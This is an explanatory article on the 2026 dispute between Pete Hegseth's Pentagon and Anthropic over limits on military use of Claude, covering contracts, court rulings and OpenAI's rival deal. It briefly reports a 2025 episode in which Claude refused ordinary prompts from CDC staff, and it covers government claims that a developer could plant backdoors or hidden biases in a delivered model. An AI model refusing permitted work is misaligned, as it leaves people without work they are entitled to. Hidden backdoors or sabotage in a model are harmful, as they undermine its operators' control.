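# How Pete Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic over military limits on Claude began

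## How the US military came to use Claude, and under what rules

In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, broke with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, meaning the large-scale collection or analysis of data about people in the United States, or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Hegseth wanted the law to be the only limit. When Anthropic kept its restrictions, he declared the company a "supply chain risk", a legal label Congress intended for sabotage by adversaries.

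Hegseth runs the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the administration and the court papers call the Department of War. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, negotiated for him. Breaking Defense reported Michael's view in *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was on the other side. He founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

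Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's military contracts came out in court. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), which ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She called nearly all of this history undisputed, in the sense that the government did not contest it before her, but much of it rests on declarations by Anthropic's own staff. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That case concerned a parallel designation under a different statute, and the judges split, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

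### Amazon, Palantir and the classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic reached them through companies that the government already trusted with its data. In June 2024, Anthropic made its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models available in Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) credits that relationship with making Anthropic the first AI company on classified systems.

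In November 2024, a partnership with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, brought Claude to the military on a larger scale. The two companies announced that officials could now use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform to sift large volumes of data, spot patterns, review documents and make decisions under time pressure. Claude ran on Amazon's cloud, in a Palantir environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, which few companies hold and which covers information up to "secret". Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that firms that had already mastered the government's contracting rules had a head start in selling AI to agencies. Anthropic, then three years old, gained that advantage by working with its partners.

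From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, again through partners' platforms. Anthropic publicly announced the models in June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), which described them as better at understanding intelligence documents, cybersecurity data, and the languages and dialects that matter to security agencies. Only people who work in classified environments may use them. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW for *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) that the models could run at the top secret level.

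Meanwhile, Anthropic was getting its own government approvals. After 18 months of vetting, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian agencies, cleared Claude for cloud work at "FedRAMP High" and at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the top grades for sensitive but unclassified data. Lin inferred that the Pentagon could not have regarded Anthropic's two restrictions as a security risk at the time, because it granted the Top Secret clearance while both were in force. That inference is fair but limited, since a facility clearance mainly shows that a company can keep secrets, and the Pentagon could trust Anthropic with secrets and still dislike its terms.

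Anthropic's first direct agreement with the Pentagon came in July 2025. Anthropic described it as a two-year prototype agreement with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, worth up to $200 million, to find good uses of AI and build trial systems tuned on Pentagon data. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar awards with the same ceiling. The Pentagon was therefore never planning to depend on one supplier, but it still largely did on its classified networks. The complaint cites press reports from February 2026 that Claude was the only frontier model on those networks, meaning the only one of the industry's most capable systems. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among Claude's uses.

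### What it means to reach Claude through a contractor

When an intelligence analyst uses Palantir's software to have Claude summarise reports, the request never reaches Anthropic. The model runs on Amazon's machines within Palantir's accredited environment, and Anthropic's part in the deployment ended when it handed the model over. Before a new version of Claude goes live, the cloud companies and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real work. They compare its answers with earlier results and with what people would have written. Anthropic responds to their feedback but neither runs nor supervises the tests.

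When the military used Claude through Palantir or another platform company, the limits on what soldiers and analysts could do with it were set by an agreement between two private companies, Anthropic and the platform company. The platform companies had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms that list what customers may not do with Claude. Michael later wrote of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

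Anthropic has stressed that the Pentagon worked under the two restrictions for a long time before objecting to them. In the complaint, the company's lawyers wrote that the Pentagon "had previously agreed to those same conditions". A month later, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) stated more cautiously that, to the company's knowledge, the Pentagon "did not object" when it began using Claude Gov. The second claim is safer to rely on, because officials who raised no objection to a clause in a supplier's contract may have weighed it and found it acceptable, or may hardly have noticed it.

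### The three limits, and how Claude Gov differs

A large language model such as Claude learns from huge amounts of text, and its makers cannot fully predict what it will produce. Anthropic therefore limits the commercial version through training, safeguards that operate while people use it, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has a weaker or altered form of each.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and one result is that Claude refuses some requests. Ordinary Claude may refuse to work with a classified document or answer a question about a military operation. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less in such cases, but put it through the same safety tests as its other models.

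The real-time safeguards are separate software that checks activity as it happens. On the commercial version, they can detect use that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes they intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives prompts risk scores and records them. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a prompt or change an answer.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is a matter of contract alone. The public version prohibits many uses, including designing weapons and watching people without their consent. The policy also lets the company set different limits for a government customer, to suit that customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic decides whether to do so, and much of the later dispute was about who should make that decision.

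Anthropic used the clause to loosen the rules considerably, permitting uses that were off limits to civilian customers. Its first exceptions, in June 2024, allowed selected agencies to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing a covert influence campaign or giving early warning of a military move. At that stage Anthropic kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the policy that covered the Pentagon's work also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

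The bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons stayed in the military version "at all times", according to Lin, who relied on a declaration from Anthropic. Other bans also remained in 2025. The government addendum to the policy prohibited those two uses "among other things", according to the brief. Anthropic offered to drop most of the others only after the Pentagon began to press for an "all lawful uses" clause.

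### Who could enforce the rules

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these rules. According to the evidence in Lin's order, the company cannot see the prompts that military users type, and it cannot access, alter or switch off a model that the Pentagon has deployed. It also cannot change a deployed model through a routine update. To make a change, it has to train a new model, which must pass the government's tests before it replaces the old one. If an officer had used Claude for something the policy forbade, the contract would not have stopped Claude from answering, and Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

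In the memorandum of 2 March 2026 that justified the supply chain label, however, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. Lin found nothing in the government's files to explain how Anthropic could do this, and by August the government's lawyers had backed away from the claim.

They kept a narrower argument, which is harder to dismiss. They said Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy preferences into a model before handing it over. Anthropic's lawyers accept part of the premise, acknowledging in their brief that the company can influence how its models behave until deployment. They answer that the government tests every model before using it. Lin added that the Pentagon's files contain no discussion of why those tests would fail to catch a hidden bias. No one in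 this exchange pointed to a case in which Anthropic had tampered with a model.

The government repeatedly pointed to Claude's refusal in 2025 of some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. According to Lin, this happened because the agency was using the general commercial model, with the limits Anthropic sets for the public, instead of Claude Gov. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to let the CDC use the model in a way that fitted the agency's mission. In the emails between Amodei and Michael, the problem is described as "now almost resolved". Lin saw no sign that anyone at the CDC suspected malice or even carelessness, or that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

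The episode is very weak evidence of sabotage. But it does show that limits designed for the general public can interfere with a government agency's ordinary work, and that the agency then needs the supplier's help to remove them. A military customer could reasonably worry about that, and Claude Gov was Anthropic's answer. Apart from the argument over usage restrictions, the company says it heard only praise from its government customers about Claude's performance.

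### Friction with the administration in 2025

Anthropic's relations with the White House were worse than its relations with the people who used Claude. In September 2025 two senior officials complained anonymously that Anthropic had turned down contractors who worked for federal law enforcement and wanted Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens (Albergotti, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, 2025). The usage policy restricted what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude, and the contractors could not easily switch because Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work. The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively, according to its politics, and of keeping the wording vague so that it could read the rules broadly. They offered no proof of the political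 motive, at least in Albergotti's account, but the wording was vague. The policy did not define "domestic surveillance" for police work, whereas OpenAI's barred "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that authorised monitoring is allowed. In October, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly attacked Anthropic's calls for more AI regulation and accused the company of trying to manipulate the government through "fearmongering", as The Philadelphia Inquirer recounts. Amodei replied on 21 October with a long post disputing what he called "inaccurate claims". He stressed how much of Trump's AI policy the company had supported and mentioned that he had met the president at an energy summit in July, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025).

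## Hegseth's case for allowing any lawful use

The Pentagon first told Anthropic to give up its restrictions in autumn 2025, when they were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models. According to Judge Lin's order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which relies here on a declaration from Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every usage restriction and accept a clause that let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic was willing to drop most of its rules, but not the two restrictions.

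Michael's account starts earlier, in August 2025, when he took over the Pentagon's AI work. He read the contracts he had inherited and found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", he told Pirate Wires (2026). He said the terms prohibited planning a strike with missiles or bombs, which is routine work for a military staff. He thought the contract would have suited an insurance company better. Michael says the Pentagon began to insist on "all lawful use" only after about three months of arguing over individual scenarios, but Anthropic says the Pentagon made the demand as soon as the GenAI.mil talks began. The emails that Lin cites start on 4 December, too late to show who is right. Either way, much of Michael's complaint about the 25 pages concerns terms that Anthropic was willing to give up.

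GenAI.mil did not include Claude when it opened. Hegseth announced the platform on 9 December, with Google's Gemini as its model, for tasks such as research and writing documents (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*).

### The January memo and the speech at SpaceX

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In a six-page memo, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), he ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order named no company and set a deadline of 180 days, which ended on 8 July.

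Hegseth made his case in a passage that redefines "Responsible AI", under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He objected to models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and he wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He attributed both problems to the same idealism, but they are separate, since a model could answer every question truthfully and still come with a contract that forbids its use in autonomous weapons.

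Hegseth explained his impatience in the rest of the memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. He wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also wanted AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A new board under Michael would meet monthly to remove obstacles and could waive any requirement not written into statute.

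Three days later, Hegseth presented the strategy in a speech, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs both SpaceX and the AI company xAI, introduced him at Starbase, the SpaceX site in Texas. Hegseth announced that xAI's model Grok would join GenAI.mil, according to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. Days earlier, Grok had drawn worldwide criticism for generating sexualised images of real people without their consent, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. Hegseth said that responsible AI now meant truthful AI, used securely and within the law, and added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." He did not name Anthropic in that passage, but press reports in the court file took the remark as a reference to it.

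### Why the Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit

Hegseth, Michael and the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, all argued that decisions about force belong to officials who answer to voters. Michael told reporters in February that no company could set policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", Breaking Defense reported. Parnell said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Fortune (2026). When Hegseth announced the break, he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

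Thayer (2026), a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, put the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that it cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This version is stronger because it explains why the Pentagon could not simply switch to another supplier. Claude had no rival on the classified networks, so for a time a limit in Anthropic's contract was close to a limit on what the military could do there with any advanced AI.

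Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he did not agree that a supplier makes one by declining to sell its product for a particular purpose. Michael's appeal to democracy also proves less than he wanted, because Congress had not decided how the military may use models like Claude. The legal publication Lawfare argued that Congress should set these rules, rather than a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive haggling over them.

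Michael answered that the rules already exist, pointing to "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and the Pentagon's long-standing regulations on autonomy in weapons. He told Bloomberg the Pentagon had assured Anthropic in writing that it worked within the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*.

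Those laws leave a large gap. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and the surveillance act generally requires a special court's approval before the government wiretaps someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. Neither clearly stops an agency from buying location histories or shopping records from commercial data brokers and having an AI model combine them. Amodei told Michael in an email that US law permits domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Michael did not really dispute the point about bought data. He told Pirate Wires that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, and asked why the Pentagon should not do the same. One answer is that AI companies cannot arrest people, though Michael would reply that the Pentagon is not a police force either.

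The rules on weapons are looser than Michael suggested. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, does not ban fully autonomous weapons. It requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate. Senior officials must review and approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those protecting a base or a ship from a sudden mass attack, are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons in urgent cases.

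The directive is also an internal rule, which the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite without Congress's approval. Hegseth did not mention it in his January memo, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo and gave Michael's new board power over non-statutory requirements. A supplier that wanted a lasting guarantee had reason to doubt that the directive provided one.

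### Missiles, drone swarms and the trouble with exceptions

Michael's most practical argument was that a supplier's limits could fail troops in combat. He liked to test Anthropic's terms with examples. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while the soldiers sleep, and only an automated laser can react in time. In another, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. That scenario came from planning for Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield, which would put some of its weapons in space.

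Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic kept agreeing to exceptions, but that he decided this could not work because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years (Associated Press, *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, SecurityWeek). An unnamed Pentagon official told Albergotti (2026), "You can't lead tactical ops by exception" (*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*).

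This argument has some merit, because a list of permitted exceptions will always lag behind events, and an officer who has to ask a lawyer whether a new threat resembles an old exception may lose time that matters. The danger comes mainly from that hesitation, since Anthropic could not block a prompt on the Pentagon's systems. If a model refused a request because of its training, that would be a separate problem, which the "all lawful uses" clause alone would not fix.

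Michael's examples were also the easiest ones for his side to argue, because both involve defence against an attack in progress, which Anthropic said it would permit. The clause he wanted was much broader and also covered attack. When Amodei tried to use that difference, Michael wrote back that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive" and called the proposed guardrails "just not workable". If that is right, an exception for missile defence could not have satisfied the Pentagon, however well Anthropic drafted it.

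### Did Anthropic ask for a veto?

The most serious charge against Anthropic was that it wanted a say in military operations. Michael wrote in his memorandum of 2 March that the company had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but he gave no details. In a court declaration on 24 March, he traced the claim to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at that meeting that it would have to call them "in real time to seek authorization for a usage exception" to one of the two restrictions.

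Journalists had already heard versions of this exchange. People familiar with the administration's view told Albergotti that Michael asked in early December whether Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A defence official described an intercontinental ballistic missile instead and dated the meeting to January in a Washington Post account, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. The official summarised Amodei's answer as saying that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out.

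Anthropic called the story "patently false". A spokesman told Albergotti that every draft contract the company had proposed would have allowed Claude to support missile defence. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, denied under oath that she or any other employee had ever told the Pentagon the company wanted an approval role, according to a TechCrunch report that Powered by AI reposted.

Michael says that 20 people in the room could confirm his version, but his own retellings vary. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had said "maybe" to an exception for hypersonic missiles, "but just call me every time". In the podcast remarks that the Associated Press quoted, he said that Anthropic had granted the exception, and he did not mention a phone call. People often shorten a story when they repeat it, so the difference does not show that he invented the call, but it does make the call weak evidence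 for so serious a charge.

Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy. She read Michael's declaration as describing an offer to make exceptions to that policy. This seems the better reading even if Amodei said exactly what Michael remembers, because a supplier that bans a use but offers to consider exceptions by phone is asking for less control than one that bans it outright. But the difference may not matter to a commander with 90 seconds to act. Michael's account therefore supports his complaint that the terms were impractical much better than it supports the claim that Anthropic wanted to approve operations.

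The appeals court was more receptive to the Pentagon's overall case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judges Katsas and Rao, over Judge Henderson's dissent, held that the department "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. The court could reach that conclusion without deciding whose account of a meeting was correct.

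### If the Pentagon wanted neither use, why not write that down?

On 26 February, Parnell posted that the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He said it only wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" and called this a "simple, common-sense request". But if the Pentagon did not want to do either thing, promising not to use Claude for them should not have interfered with its plans.

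When a reporter put the question to Michael that day for CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, he replied that the law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". He also said that the United States had to prepare for what China might do with AI, and that the Pentagon would never promise a company in writing that it would not defend itself. By then the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge the existing surveillance laws and weapons policies in the contract, and had invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. Anthropic answered that the new wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

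Michael's two reasons conflict. If existing rules firmly prohibited autonomous weapons, a contract that repeated the prohibition would not weaken the country's defences. His point about China makes sense only if the Pentagon might one day want such weapons. A week later, he said openly on the podcast that it would, and that he needed a partner who would "work with me on autonomous, because someday it'll be real". Parnell's denial may have been accurate about the Pentagon's plans for February 2026, but Anthropic was negotiating over what the military could do with Claude later.

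The two sides seem to have meant different things by "mass surveillance". Michael said that spying on Americans was "not our business" and belonged, if anywhere, with agencies like the FBI. Yet he also complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its model. Someone who thinks of mass surveillance as illegal wiretapping can sincerely reject it and still want to analyse bought or public data about millions of people. Anthropic intended its restriction to cover that analysis too.

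The Pentagon could have given a better reply than Michael's. A written ban has to be interpreted, so a supplier could argue that a programme breaks the ban even after the government's lawyers have approved it. Officials had already complained in 2025 that Anthropic's surveillance terms were vague. A department that intends to obey the law could still refuse to argue with a contractor about what a contract means. That is a reasonable ground for wanting tighter wording or another supplier, but a weaker one for insisting on no written ban at all.

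### Which rivals had accepted the clause

Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. His officials had been pressing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", even in weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Officials told the Washington Post that the other three companies had accepted this standard for unclassified work by late February.

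That was a fairly easy concession. One source told Axios for *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* that people on the unclassified network would mostly be polishing presentations, and nobody would be building autonomous weapons there. The clause had real consequences on the classified networks, where only xAI had clearly agreed to it. Axios reported on 19 February that xAI would accept "all lawful use" at any level of classification, and within days officials described Grok as on board for classified work. Michael held shares in xAI while negotiating with its competitor, according to financial disclosures that the Guardian and ProPublica reported.

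Officials were confident that Google and OpenAI would follow, but people close to those talks told Axios this was far from settled. OpenAI said it would need a new or modified agreement before moving into classified work, and Google declined to comment. Executives at both companies shared some of Amodei's worries about how the military might use their models. One official admitted that the public fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone of the negotiations with the others.

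## Anthropic's case for the two restrictions

By the last weeks of the talks, Anthropic had offered to drop most of the rules in the 25 pages of terms that had annoyed Michael. But it refused to drop them all, and it had never supplied a model to any customer without a usage policy. According to the brief that Anthropic filed in April, Amodei also told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. Anthropic kept its ban on mass domestic surveillance because it thought the law had fallen behind the technology, and its ban on fully autonomous weapons because it thought Claude would make mistakes. A better model would, on the face of it, answer the objection to weapons, but it would make the surveillance problem worse.

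### What stayed allowed

Amodei defined the limits most fully in his public statement of 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline. In it, he supported the use of AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". An analyst could therefore use Claude to study a foreign army's messages or to look for a foreign agent inside the United States. He also listed operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses.

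He limited the weapons restriction to systems that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. Under his definition, Claude could help find a target and plan the attack, provided a person decided whether to carry it out.

The two restrictions still left the Pentagon many uses for Claude. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In the July 2025 agreements, Anthropic and its three rivals agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep"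 with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". Anthropic had never opposed all military work, and Amodei did not claim that it had.

### Surveillance that breaks no law

As an example, Amodei wrote that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

Suppose an agency buys a person's location data, browsing data and contact records. The location data shows a phone at one address overnight and at a church hall every Thursday evening. The browsing data shows that somebody at that address reads about alcoholism. The contact records link the phone to a dozen others whose owners meet in the same hall. Each record reveals little alone, but together they identify a person with a drinking problem and the other members of a support group. An investigator with enough time could always have worked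 this out about one person, but the labour involved protected nearly everybody else. A powerful model removes that protection because it can, as Amodei put it, assemble such data "automatically and at massive scale".

Everything in the example is lawful, so an "all lawful uses" clause would permit it. In the private talks, Anthropic had argued that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to Judge Lin's order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei added in his statement that the intelligence agencies had acknowledged the privacy concerns about buying data, and that members of both parties in Congress opposed the practice.

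Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Engineers could in principle fix that fault, but fixing it would not have changed Anthropic's position.

Amodei had set out the political reasoning on 26 January in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on his website. He argued that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He wanted absolute bans on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. Michael later accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity, and publishing an essay on these topics during the talks probably helped the company's public case. But Amodei's concern was not new, since he had been warning about catastrophic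 risks from AI for years (Fortune, 2026).

### Who gave Anthropic the right?

In a 28 February interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei argued that Congress needed to set the guardrails. He did not claim that a company was the right body to settle the matter.

Congress, however, already knew about bought data. Amodei himself said that members of both parties had objected to it, yet it remained legal, so Michael could fairly say that elected officials had had their chance. One reply is that legislators usually act late. In an essay that discusses AI regulation, Amodei described the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma explains why the law has a gap, but not why a company should fill it.

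Amodei's better answer was that a company needs no mandate to decline to sell something. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and in the February statement he promised to keep Claude available in the meantime, on the terms Anthropic had proposed, "for as long as required". A company that wanted a hold over military operations would be unlikely to volunteer to leave. Anthropic had also written the two restrictions into its contract terms and then argued about them in public, so they do not fit the government's fear, in Lawfare's summary, of hidden guardrails that serve the company's "private view of morality".

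An objection from the other side is that if AI can reconstruct anybody's life from scattered data, it can do so to a Brazilian or a German, and Anthropic's restriction would not have protected either of them. The best defence is that a government that watches its own population in bulk can intimidate the voters, journalists and opponents who are supposed to control it, but has much less of that power over people abroad. This fits Amodei's January essay, in which he wrote of preventing "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and US surveillance law makes a similar distinction. It is a good reason to treat domestic surveillance as the greater danger, but it does not make surveillance of foreigners harmless.

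The word "mass" caused more practical trouble. Looking up one suspect in a bought database sounds like a targeted search, but somebody first has to collect the records of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. This became the central issue in the talks. The Pentagon agreed to close loopholes in its pledges but insisted on using Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans, including search histories, GPS movements and financial transactions, according to Briefly's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*, a summary of a report in The Atlantic. Amodei told his staff in a memo, which later leaked, that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He called the request "very suspicious", according to RoboRhythms' blog post *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*.

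Michael was still negotiating the wording on 4 March. In an email that Anthropic filed in court, he asked to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". This seemingly small change could have mattered a lot if, as seems likely, those words introduced a list of laws. Where no law expressly permits an agency to run bought records through an AI model and none forbids it, a lawyer could argue that Anthropic's wording ruled out the practice and Michael's allowed it.

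### Weapons that Claude was not ready for

In the February statement, Amodei did not oppose fully autonomous weapons on principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. Models like Claude are unpredictable, and Lin noted that the risk grows when they act with little or no human supervision. An analyst may catch the error if Claude misreads an intelligence report, but an error by a model that fires a missile without human review may kill American troops or civilians.

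Amodei explained the proposed guardrails to Michael in a detailed email on 15 January. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from a wish to second-guess the Pentagon's operations. This explanation was sensible, because a developer knows things about its model that a customer does not. But the Pentagon tests weapons too, and Amodei's public statement included no error rates that would let others judge how far Claude fell short.

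If reliability were the only problem, the two sides could have agreed on a test and lifted the ban once Claude passed it. Amodei came close to proposing this. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Michael also wanted a partner for work on autonomy, though he may have wanted one that set no conditions. Even so, the two positions were closer than either man made them sound.

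Still, reliability was probably not the only problem. In the January essay Amodei treated autonomous weapons as a more complicated case than surveillance, and his main concern was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", The Decoder reported. An ordinary army needs thousands of people to carry out an order, and some of them may refuse a monstrous one, while an army of machines might need only a handful of people. Better engineering would not remove that danger and could easily increase it. In the February statement Amodei also asked for oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", so a more accurate Claude would not have met all his conditions. Anthropic told the court that giving up its essential limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which suggests that its objection was moral as well as technical.

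The term "fully autonomous" could cover too little or too much. Amodei's definition covered only weapons that take people out of the loop "entirely", so a system whose operator approves dozens of targets a minute might pass as partially autonomous, even if the operator has no time to think about any of them. Michael's automatic anti-drone laser is fully autonomous on a plain reading, yet Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence. Careful drafting could have dealt with both cases if Michael had been willing to accept exceptions.

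### The deal OpenAI signed instead

Hours after Hegseth announced the break, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". It also includes parts of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes". If the red lines are binding despite that clause, a similar contract could perhaps have included Anthropic's limits too.

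The first version of the contract added little to existing rules. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels" of human judgement, this clause may forbid very little. The contract also listed the main surveillance statutes and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The published passages did not mention purchased data.

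On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger wording on surveillance. The new text prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Buying such data is legal, and Amodei had given nearly the same example. Within days of the break, the Pentagon had therefore accepted a limit from OpenAI that went further than the law, although Michael had said that no company could set one. The words "deliberate" and "intentionally" weaken the limit, because an agency that searched bulk data for some other purpose and learned a lot about Americans in the process could say that it had not set out to track anybody. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the models without a new agreement. OpenAI announced no matching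 change on weapons.

OpenAI argued that its limits were also easier to enforce than Anthropic's. It would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and its security-cleared staff would stay involved. It criticised other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies, which was a fair description of Claude Gov. But running models in the cloud is less of a safeguard than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the device itself, but a drone with a working data link could get its targets from a remote model. Claude also already ran in the cloud.

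The Pentagon signed with OpenAI, which said it could update its safety software while the military was using the models. Only days later, Michael called Anthropic a risk because it might tamper with Claude. Technical control alone can hardly explain his concern about Anthropic.

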